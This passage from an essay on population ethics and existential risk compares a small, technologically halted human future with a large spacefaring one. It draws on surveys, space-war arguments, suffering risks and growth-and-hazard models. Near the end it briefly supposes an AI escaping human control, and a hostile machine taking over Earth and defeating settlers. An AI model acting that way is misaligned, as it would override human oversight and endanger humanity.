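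Someone who cares about human achievement also has reason to be careful with technology that might cause extinction, which would leave human projects unfinished. The case for going ahead is strongest when restraint would permanently rule out a great achievement and the danger is small. Temporary restraint gives people more time to finish what they have started.

### Would life in a small future be good?

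Torres stipulates long and healthy lives, but the forum contributor H.F. proposed keeping the world of 2010, in which lives would stay about as long as they are now. One reader replied that dying is bad, and added that people could still work on longer lives without artificial general intelligence, though it would be harder.

Even on Torres's plateau, with 8 billion people and a life expectancy of 95, about 84 million people would die every year. If the population stayed at 8 billion, curing ageing would not increase the total amount of life, because there would still be 8 billion years of life in each calendar year, shared among fewer people over time. The case for a cure would then rest on the frailty and grief it would prevent, and on whether one life of a thousand years is better than ten lives of a hundred. People might reasonably disagree about the second point, since the shorter lives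 would give more people a chance to exist and see the world for the first time.

H.F. suspected that human intelligence might not be enough to cure ageing or cancer, and argued that attempts to escape mortality would probably cause more death and suffering than they prevented. H.F. preferred to improve society for people who live 70 or 80 years. The prediction of net harm is more plausible for a technology that might kill everyone than for ordinary research on ageing, and H.F. gave no estimate to justify applying it to both. A small future with a narrower ban could include much longer lives.

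The treatment of animals could matter even more than human health. If people kept killing 68 billion animals a year for food, the 2012 estimate, a steady population with 80 million births a year would kill about 850 animals for every person born. H.F. called the present treatment of animals atrocious, but did not see why replacing farms with cell-grown meat would require AI. Another participant suggested that AI might help indirectly, because people with more free time and better health might become more sensitive to animals. That is speculative, and people can stop eating meat without any new technology, so a small future would not have to include factory farming.

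It is also unclear how much human unhappiness a good enough future could contain. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans about worlds that mixed extreme happiness, like falling in love, with extreme unhappiness, like torture. On average, participants thought that about 75% of the people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the figure does not show how people weigh happiness against suffering in general. But it suggests that many people would not accept a small future merely because the happy outnumbered the miserable.

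A society without invention might also become dull. Scheffler's infertile world gives one reason to worry, because a permanent halt could take away the point of some research even though future generations would still exist. But most people are not inventors, and for most of human history people saw little technological change in their lifetimes. Friendship, music and raising children do not become less interesting because earlier generations enjoyed them too. Whether boredom would be a serious problem depends mainly on the scope of the ban. A society that avoided a few technologies could still have mathematics, exploration and new kinds of art for a very long time.

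The largest loss in a small future might be experiences that people there could not even imagine. The New York Review of Books quotes Ord's hope for "possible experiences and modes of thought beyond our present understanding". People would not notice the absence of such experiences, but they might still lack something valuable. We would probably think the same of a society without music, even if its members were content. But we know what music is like, and it is harder to say how much humanity should risk for experiences that nobody has had. A good human life would not be bad without them.

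### What people think about extinction and size

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how people without philosophical training compare extinction with a disaster that humanity survives. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% judged human extinction to be bad. The main experiments adapted Parfit's three cases: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked these from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

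They repeated the question under four other conditions. In one, they replaced people with zebras, and in another, they replaced death with sterility. In the third, they asked participants to consider long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe. In the fourth, they told participants that survivors would go on to have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the cases in the expected order.

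| Sample | No prompt | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term prompt | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95% |

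In the two public samples, every increase over the unprompted question was statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, but also care about how good the future would be. The final step, from the long-term prompt to the utopian description, changed the certainty of a long future as well as its quality, because a long future was only possible in the first but guaranteed in the second.

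The utopian description is especially relevant to the small future because it did not include a larger population. After the partial catastrophe, humanity recovered to "its original size" and then lived well for a very long time. Most participants thought that losing this future would make extinction uniquely bad, so they did not seem to need the prospect of vastly more people. But participants did not compare this future with a larger one, and its world without sadness was more utopian than Torres's plateau.

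More recent surveys suggest that people care about achievements as well as lives. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66–70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad, while 21–27% thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The concern about lost progress resembles the argument from unfinished business, although a small future would keep past progress and give up only some of what might have followed.

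Caviola and colleagues tested size more directly. They asked participants to compare happy civilisations that lasted for millions of years and differed only in population. They also told participants that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overcrowding. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the larger population, the 402 people who judged happy civilisations gave these average answers:

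- 5.12 for 10,000 people rather than 1,000;
- 4.33 for 10 million rather than 1 million;
- 3.71 for 10 billion rather than 1 billion.

On average, participants slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. The median ideal size they named for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The instructions left open whether other humans lived elsewhere, so these answers do not show that people wanted humanity as a whole to be that small. Some participants also mentioned overcrowding in their comments, despite the instructions.

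Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears that found a similar division. Only 46% of participants thought that "many more" than 10 billion people with excellent lives would be better than 10 billion, and the share fell to 35% when the lives were merely good. Concerns about overpopulation probably affected those answers too.

In another of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, participants strongly preferred a smaller, happier population to a larger, less happy one with the same total happiness. For instance, they favoured 4 billion people at a happiness level of 60 over 6 billion at 40. Only about a third of those judging happy populations correctly calculated the total for each civilisation, but the pattern held among those who did. In later experiments, prompting participants to reflect made them more favourable to populations with greater total welfare,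 so people's first answers may understate how much they would value a larger future after thinking about it. The largest population in these experiments was 10 billion, and people might react quite differently to a choice between billions on Earth and trillions of times as many in space.

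## Might a large spacefaring future be worse than a small one?

The comparisons so far have mostly involved a large future in which people live well. If expansion into space instead brought war, tyranny or misery to vast numbers of people, a small future could be better even on the total view.

### Dangers close to Earth

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make a global catastrophe more likely. He concentrates on the solar system, so his case does not depend on anyone reaching another star. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, picks out six mechanisms:

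- Expansion creates new opportunities for war. Weapons in orbit, for instance, could strike anywhere on Earth within minutes.
- Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, which would turn a rare natural hazard into a weapon.
- Settlers may abandon the restraints that people on Earth have placed on dangerous technologies.
- Expansion makes despotism easier. A state with sole control of orbit could dictate to every other state, and the rulers of a fragile space habitat would have reason to watch everyone in it, since one saboteur might kill them all.
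- Isolated populations would grow apart in biology and culture until they were effectively aliens to one another.
- Settling space would require powerful new technologies, some with dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Deudney supports some uses of space, including satellites and other projects that protect Earth's environment or reduce the danger of nuclear war. A small future could include all of these.

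Roy (2020), an engineer who reviewed *Dark Skies*, objects that aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes can deliver nuclear weapons without going into space. He also expects people to develop artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic enhancement whether or not they leave Earth, because the advantages are so great. His first objection seems right, but the second assumes that technological restraint will fail. If restraint succeeded on Earth, space settlements beyond Earth's control might well develop these technologies anyway.

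On asteroids, Gottlieb replies that we have to compare the added risk of a deliberate impact with the reduced risk of a natural one. This comparison may favour Deudney, because the natural risk from large asteroids is only about 1 in 120,000 a century. Even if deflection removed that risk completely, an equally small added risk of a deliberate impact would cancel the benefit, and it is hard to be confident that the risk of misuse would stay below that level.

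Roy shares the worry about misuse and adds that a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". That is an exaggeration. A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry the energy of about 11 billion tonnes of TNT, enough for an appalling disaster but thousands of times less than the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The description could fit a much heavier starship.

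### War between the stars

Torres extended the argument to other stars in a 2018 article in *Futures*, inspired by Deudney's then unpublished book. In a Nautilus essay the same year, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres concluded that humanity's annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe.

The argument starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight over scarce resources, out of fear that others might attack first, and to gain a reputation that deterred attackers. Each act of violence would give everyone else more reason to strike. Hobbes's solution was a "Leviathan", an authority strong enough to keep the peace.

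Torres thinks that no Leviathan could govern many star systems. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs the argument, gives three reasons. Settlers on different planets would evolve into different species, especially if they redesigned their own bodies and minds. These species might struggle to understand one another's emotions and motives. The distances between them would prevent common institutions and let misunderstandings grow. They might also build weapons so destructive that the threat of retaliation, which depends on mutual understanding, would no longer keep the peace. Torres imagines, for instance, a colony that decides to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

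The claim about distance has some historical support. Gottlieb cites Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can hold together if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. Mars is within those limits, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a radio message would take about 17 times longer than the three-month limit.

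Countries on Earth often stay at peace without a world government. Some scholars credit democracy, since democracies tend not to fight each other, and others credit trade. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that distant colonies would be democratic or would trade.

This shows at most that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. To argue from that possibility alone, Torres replaces maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin, "the longer the delay, the better". But maximin ignores probabilities, so it would reject expansion even if the chance of such a war were one in a trillion, as long as nothing equally bad could happen on Earth. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* objects that reasoning from remote possibilities would count against many everyday activities. Such reasoning might also encourage the pre-emptive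 attacks that Torres fears, since people who use it are the most likely to strike at a speculative threat.

### Would distance cause wars or prevent them?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote the most detailed reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that human aggression is a product of natural selection, and that Torres has no grounds for projecting it onto beings who no longer evolve biologically. Minds that live in computers and can copy themselves easily would have no genes to pass on and little reason to fight over territory.

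This reply deals with inherited aggression better than with fear. Two peaceful civilisations might each fear an attack by the other and decide to strike first. Ćirković also seems to bring selection back elsewhere in the paper. Torres had suggested that space would fill with civilisations pursuing all sorts of strange goals. Ćirković answers that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to making paperclips, so the stranger goals would die out. But if competition removes some civilisations, the survivors may be the ones that are good at winning conflicts.

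His argument about distance is stronger. An attacker would have to send forces across light years against a defender with far better supplies and information. An attacker that wanted resources could more easily take them from one of the billions of undefended stars, and one that wanted converts could send messages. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* similarly asks why anyone should care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about.

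These points make wars of conquest unlikely, but an attacker driven by fear would only need to destroy the other side first. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether a civilisation could do this from another star, and whether the victim could see the attack coming or retaliate. Distance protects everyone if defence is easy, but it makes matters worse if a hidden first strike would succeed, because nobody can inspect a neighbour's weapons or quickly ask what it intends.

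Ćirković has a good case against the most extreme weapons that Torres mentions. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy, and would take tens of millions of years. In a later paper, *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) allows that smaller weapons might be used in space wars. A weapon that could sterilise one planet at a time would be enough for much of Torres's argument.

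Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all expansion alike. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so a settlement on Mars would not create the problems of a galactic civilisation. This seems right. But he also compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars with those in ancient empires, and Kohler's estimate of three months suggests that those empires could not have coped with such long delays. Torres's argument is therefore much weaker against a few colonies near Earth than against settling other stars, and it leaves room for a small future with a second settlement as insurance.

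Ćirković objects on moral grounds that if diversity leads to war, it should be even more dangerous on Earth, where enemies can easily reach each other. Torres's reasoning would then justify suppressing diversity here by force, which Ćirković finds repugnant. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep humanity on Earth while it transforms itself. It is less serious for a small future in which nobody develops the technologies that would split humanity into different species, although a government might have to restrict people's freedom to stop them from developing those technologies.

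Finally, Ćirković argues that staying on Earth also carries risks. Natural disasters would eventually wipe out a species with only one home, and alien civilisations might take the resources that humanity gave up. If Torres were right that spacefaring species become aggressive, an Earthbound humanity would be an easy target. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, so it is hard to say how much weight the threat from them deserves. Natural disasters give little reason to hurry into space. Ćirković cites the traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing human extinction each year, which implies a risk of about 0.01% over 10,000 years.

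### How suffering grows with size

Besides the risk of war, a large future could carry s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. A larger future could contain more suffering because more beings could suffer. If one life in a million in Bostrom's biological space future were miserable, there would be 10^26 miserable lives, more than a billion times the total number of human lives on Torres's plateau.

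That future could still be overwhelmingly happy, so s-risks as defined here include futures that many people would welcome. Gottlieb points out that adding people will almost always add some suffering, so he prefers a narrower test. He counts a future as a suffering catastrophe only if the lives in it are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been.

A large future also gives more groups a chance to do something terrible. If each of 10 million independent civilisations had a one-in-a-million chance of deliberately creating a world of torment, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 99.995%. Torres similarly argues that with so many future beings, someone would run computer simulations full of suffering minds. Ćirković replies that Torres leaves out the happy simulations that others would create. Both may be right, in which case whether a large future is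 worse depends on how we weigh the suffering against the happiness.

People can cause suffering without malice. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) thinks that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if humans stayed in control. For example, they might spread wild animals to other planets, where most could have short and painful lives. They might also create digital minds for useful work and neglect their welfare, much as people who want cheap meat neglect the welfare of chickens. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, adds that greater computing power would make it possible to create far more suffering.

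Gottlieb is more hopeful about suffering of this kind. People keep factory farms because they want meat, not because they want animals to suffer, so meat grown from cells could satisfy them without the cruelty. Space settlers would have a particular reason to develop it, since raising cattle in a colony would be impractical. However, new technology has created cruelty that nobody intended. A century ago, few people who expected moral progress would have predicted the growth of factory farming, and future people might overlook suffering in digital minds even more easily.

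### Suffering-focused theories and the small future

Suffering-focused theories hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Gottlieb distinguishes three versions of negative utilitarianism, the best-known family of such theories. The strong version counts only suffering. The lexical threshold version counts both, but holds that no amount of happiness can make up for a certain amount of suffering. The weak version gives suffering more weight than happiness.

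People can use a thought experiment by Althaus, which Gottlieb describes, to find out how much weight they give suffering relative to happiness. They imagine creating a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then decide how many people the utopia would need to make the world worth creating. Someone who answers 10,000 gives suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness.

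It may seem obvious that people with such views should prefer a small future, but this follows only under special conditions. Suppose that each life contains *h* units of happiness and *s* units of suffering on average, and that suffering counts *w* times as much. A future with *N* lives is then worth

*N*(*h* − *ws*)

If *h* and *s* are the same in both futures, the small future is never better than both the large one and extinction. When *h* is greater than *ws*, both futures are good and the large one is better. When *h* is less than *ws*, both are worse than extinction, though the small one is less bad. The small future can be the best of the three only if its balance of happiness and suffering is better than the large one's. For example, with a weight of 10, a small future with 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering would be good, while a large future with only 5 would be bad.

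On the stronger suffering-focused views, the length of a small future is a reason to reject it, even if most lives in it are good. If only suffering counts, every extra century makes things worse. The same is probably true on the lexical version, because a population of 8 billion could hardly last a billion years without someone suffering terribly. If people also kept killing animals for food at the 2012 rate, they would kill nearly 7 × 10^19 over that time.

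Wild animals would go on suffering if humanity disappeared, as Ćirković points out. A human society that improved their lives might prevent more suffering than it caused, and even a strict negative utilitarian would then want it to continue. But people might not choose to help wild animals, and people in a small future might lack the technology to help most of them.

These theories also give no one a good reason to try to cause extinction. An attempt might fail and leave the survivors in a more brutal world, and it would disregard what nearly everyone else values. Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to focus on making a spacefaring future good if it happens, rather than opposing others' hopes of settling space.

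Ćirković (2022) dismisses arguments from s-risks because he thinks they depend on negative utilitarianism, which he calls very much a minority view. But the total view also counts suffering, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should still reject a large future if it would probably contain more suffering than happiness.

### Is the large future good in expectation?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, preventing extinction is compared to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. Suppose that a large future has a value of +1 with probability *q* and −*k* otherwise, where extinction is worth zero. Its expected value is *q* − (1 − *q*)*k*, which is positive only if

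*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good, *k* is 1 and the large future needs more than a 50% chance of going well. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad, the large future needs more than a 91% chance. A high *k* could reflect a future with extremely intense suffering, or a moral theory that gives suffering extra weight.

Comparing a large future with a small one, instead of with extinction, raises the threshold for *q*. If the small future is guaranteed and has value *v* on the same scale, *q* must exceed (*k* + *v*)/(1 + *k*). On the total view, *v* is so tiny that the thresholds hardly change. But if the small future is worth half as much as a good large one, they rise to 75% and about 95%.

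Attitudes to risk matter too. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people should be allowed to give worse possible outcomes more weight than expected value does, and that doing so can favour hastening extinction. One simple rule of this kind replaces *q* with *q*². The large future then needs a 71% chance of going well to beat extinction if *k* is 1, and a 95% chance if *k* is 10.

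None of this establishes the values of *q* and *k*. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate whether humanity's survival would be good overall. They treat survival as roughly equivalent to settling space, because nearly all the lives they expect are in futures where humanity does so.

They first ask what would happen if the present world simply spread to other planets. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. In their model, the expanded world is good if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They conclude that extrapolating from the present cannot settle the question.

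Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future people will want. People with advanced technology will shape the world to fit their preferences, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think those preferences will probably either resemble what we would value after careful reflection or concern things we are neutral about. The preferences are very unlikely to be the exact opposite of what we would value. Far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer, so deliberate efforts should create much more happiness than misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion has positive expected value on most theories that judge outcomes by welfare, but not on those that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

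The argument is weakest on suffering that nobody intends. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that if future people are indifferent to the digital minds they use as tools, the effects on those minds will be neutral on average. A commenter in the forum thread *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* answered that indifference to chickens has harmed them. Breeding them for productivity has left them with chronic pain and other health problems. One of the article's authors agreed that this part of the argument was speculative and said the later parts were more robust.

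Critics also doubt that good intentions are enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a very good future needs many things to go right at once. If so, well-meaning people could easily miss it, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. Future people might also be wrong to approve of their world, since any society that expands is likely to think that life is worth spreading, whether or not that is true.

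A more fundamental disagreement is about whether some people's happiness can compensate for the suffering of others. On the total view, a world where everyone has a wonderful life and nobody suffers is worse than some world with a larger number of people in constant agony, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A large future might resemble a milder form of the second world, with vast numbers of contented people and a miserable minority that is a small share of the population but still an enormous number of people. Those who reject the conclusion can accept all of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's predictions about human kindness and still prefer that humanity stay small. But theories that avoid the conclusion have troubling implications too, including that a future full of joy may be worse than no future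 because a few people in it suffer terribly.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether humanity could expand cautiously and let wiser descendants decide whether to stop. They think this option has some value, but not much, because it would help least in the worst futures, where cruel or indifferent rulers would not give up space for moral reasons. In one calculation, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07.

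They offer pessimists another reason to want humanity to survive, which is that someone else might settle space instead. Aliens, or an artificial intelligence that had escaped human control, might care less than humans do about the things we value. The possibility of aliens also matters for a small future, because a humanity that stayed on Earth would leave the rest of space to them. Suppose human expansion would be bad, but aliens would settle the same region with probability *p* if humans did not, and their expansion would be *x* times as bad. Human expansion is then the lesser evil only if *px* is greater than 1. If the chance of alien settlement is 10%, for example, alien expansion would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours.

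## Does halting technology make a long future more likely?

Halting technology would avoid the dangers of new inventions, but not those of nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other existing technology. Whether a halt made a long future more likely would depend mainly on whether a society that kept advancing would ever become safe.

Bostrom separates state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in a given condition. While countries keep nuclear arsenals, for example, every year brings some chance of nuclear war, and the total risk grows with time. A transition risk arises once, when humanity passes from one condition to another, such as when it switches on the first machine far more intelligent than people. Waiting doesn't add to a transition risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

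A single technology can carry both transition risk and state risk. An experiment on a dangerous virus might start a pandemic the first time scientists try it, which is a transition risk, and knowledge of the method might help a terrorist decades later, which is a state risk. A permanent halt removes all future transition risks, but it also means living indefinitely with any state risk that people can't remove with the tools they have.

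### One dangerous step or a long wait

Suppose one society halts and then faces a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, while another accepts a single 10% risk and faces no risk afterwards. The halted society's chance of lasting *n* centuries is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 90% after about 105 centuries. Halting therefore gives a better chance of surviving for any period up to about 10,500 years, but a worse chance of surviving longer. H.F. imagined humanity staying much as it was for at least 10,000 years, and the two societies are almost equally likely to last that long.

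If a halted society faces a risk *r* each century, its cumulative risk equals a one-time risk *q* after ln(1 − *q*)/ln(1 − *r*) centuries. The table gives the number of centuries for different values of *q* and *r*.

| Risk per century after a halt | Single risk of 1% | Single risk of 10% | Single risk of 50% | Single risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
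| 1% | 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |

If the advancing society becomes perfectly safe, its chance of having survived eventually exceeds the halted society's, even if it first took a 90% risk. But perfect safety is a strong assumption. Suppose the halted society faces a 0.1% risk per century, and the advancing society still faces some risk each century after taking the 10% risk. If that remaining risk is 0.05%, the advancing society's chance of having survived takes 211 centuries to catch up. If the remaining risk is 0.1%, its chance never catches up, because it took the 10% risk without becoming any safer than the halted society.

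One can also compare each society's expected lifespan, which is about 1/*r* centuries for the halted one and (1 − *q*)/*s* centuries for the one that advances. Advancing gives the longer expected future only if *s* is less than (1 − *q*)*r*. If *q* is 10%, the later danger must be less than 90% of what it would be under a halt, and if *q* is 90%, it must be less than 10%.

Even a risk of 0.01% per century, or about one in a million per year, is far too high for either society to last a billion years. Lasting for Torres's full plateau would require the risk to keep falling, with or without new technology.

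### How dangerous is the technology humanity already has?

Nobody knows what risk a halted society would face, and published estimates of the present danger differ by a factor of several hundred. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adopts a figure of 0.1% a year from a British review of climate economics. At that rate, a halted society would face as much total risk over 105 years as from a one-time 10% chance of catastrophe.

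*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses much lower estimates of the extinction risk during a dangerous period brought on by scientific progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put the risk at 0.00016% a year, and specialists put it at 0.00385%. If those rates applied after a halt, the total risk of extinction would reach 10% after about 66,000 years at the superforecasters' rate, or 2,700 years at the specialists' rate.

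History is not enough to determine whether halting technology would make a long future more likely. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving the first 80 years with them.

High estimates of existential risk for the coming century may also be of little help in judging a halt. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over that period. Ord puts the risk from climate change at only one in a thousand and the risk from nature at one in ten thousand. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he named engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human goals as risks he expected over the next hundred years. A halt would avoid much of that danger if it came early enough, but might make the danger permanent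 if it came just after such technologies became widespread.

A halted society could also make itself safer without inventing anything. Countries could dismantle their nuclear weapons, tighten the rules for laboratories and settle the disputes most likely to lead to war. People would still know how to build the weapons, so the risk would probably never reach zero, but it need not stay at its level on the day of the halt.

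### Does the dangerous period end?

Thorstad's argument is about the value of reducing existential risk, but it applies just as well to a choice about technology. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk *r*, and the future is worth (1 − *r*)/*r* times as much as a single century. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth 999. The formula is the same whether or not a society is developing new technology, so someone who thinks the risk will stay at 20% should expect a short future either way.

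People who estimate a high risk today and still hope for a long future usually believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. With *N* dangerous centuries at risk *r*, followed by a lower risk *s*, the expected number of centuries is

[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*](1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N*(1 − *s*)/*s*

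The table shows how many centuries an advancing society could expect if the risk during the dangerous period were 20% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 | 119 |

A society that halted before the danger began, and faced a 0.1% risk per century, could expect to last 999 centuries. Of the cases in the table, advancing does better only when the later risk is 0.01% and the danger ends within ten centuries. But a society that halted during the dangerous period, and remained at a 20% risk per century, could expect to last only four centuries, which is worse than every case in the table.

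Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall as far and as fast as this hope requires. Sagan thought humanity had become more powerful without becoming wise enough to handle that power, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad considers a country with 5% of the world's people joining a united world. Its government would then be responsible for twenty times as many people, which he estimates could make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to that government. That is far less than this hope requires. And a government much more patient than its voters might not stay in power.

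Thorstad is equally sceptical that settling space would end the danger soon. Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for little of the risk in Ord's estimate. A hostile machine that had taken over Earth could probably also defeat a few settlers on Mars. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI might end the danger by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because it may be the most direct way for an advanced society to become safe. Humanity would also have to survive the creation of that entity and live well under its control.

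Halting technology might answer Sagan's complaint by giving wisdom time to catch up with power, which is a good argument for temporary restraint. But if people learn too slowly to handle new weapons, they may also be too slow to get rid of the old ones. Ord told Fitch that he sees the present danger as a narrow ledge that humanity has to cross, rather than a cliff from which it can step back. That comparison suits someone who expects safety on the far side, but Thorstad objects that nobody has given a good reason to expect it.

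### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to supply that reason with an economic model. They begin with a world where the hazard rate *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A* and never reaches zero. The total risk over all time is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/(d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

and the chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe is exp(−*X*). The second integral adds up the danger at each level of technology, divided by the speed at which society passes through that level. If society moves twice as fast through a dangerous range, it runs half the risk there. Faster progress may therefore make the next few decades more dangerous while reducing the total risk, because it also brings forward the time when the danger ends. If the danger never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and speed makes no difference to whether catastrophe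 eventually comes. A permanent halt also makes *X* infinite, because the hazard stays at a fixed level above zero forever.

This assumes that advanced technology may become safe without explaining why. The next version of the model adds a government that can give up consumption in return for safety. Technology at level *A* allows people to consume an amount *A*, they actually consume a fraction *x* of it, and the hazard rate is

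*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*

where *k* is a constant and *β* is greater than *α*. New technology always makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. But because *β* is greater than *α*, people can always reduce the danger by keeping their old standard of living and spending everything they gain from new technology on safety.

A poor society spends nothing on safety, because it badly needs the extra consumption and has a less valuable future to protect. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less, and it gives up a growing share of its consumption to avoid losing everything. So the hazard rate first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one in pollution as countries become richer.

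Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *γ*, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. Humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if *γ* is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take from the middle of the range in macroeconomic research.

In their simulation, which can be read as starting in 1949, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If society instead halted technology today and the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, its chance of survival would fall below 65% in about 430 years. Even if technology keeps advancing, with these numbers it must grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance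 of lasting forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation illustrates how growth could make humanity safer, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is. They chose some of its numbers so that the hazard would match the 0.1% estimate and begin to fall at a convenient point on the graph.

### Where the model fails

The claim that a halt makes catastrophe inevitable applies to an infinite future, which no society has. If a halted society faced a yearly risk of destruction of one in 100 million from its own technology and one in a million from nature, it would have about a 1% chance of destroying itself before nature destroyed it. Yet its chance of survival in the model would still be zero. If the human-made risk were instead 0.1% per century, the chance of destroying itself first would be 91%. The model's conclusion is therefore reasonable when the risk from existing technology is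 high and misleading when it is very low.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay about the paper, does not account for this when it claims that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". Besides, catastrophe would be just as certain for an advanced society whose risk never fell below some fixed level.

A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that humanity might do better to halt technology if it faces little danger now and would have to pass through a very dangerous period to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result still holds in that case over an infinite future, but the commenter could well be right if the future lasts only 10,000 years.

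*The Returns to Science* models a programme that speeds up science by a year and so exposes people to an extra year of danger. The programme reduces the overall risk of extinction only if it also lowers the yearly risk by about 2% from then on.

The model also uses "technology" to cover almost everything that affects risk, including advances in game theory that might help countries avoid nuclear war. A halt in this sense would freeze much more than a ban on new machines and organisms would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why this matters with an example in which safety improves over time regardless of what happens to technology. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the chance is zero. They don't calculate the effect of a halt, but if technology stays at its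 starting level of 1, the chance of survival is 37%, the highest of the three. If safety comes mainly from institutions that need time to learn, a halt can be the safest choice.

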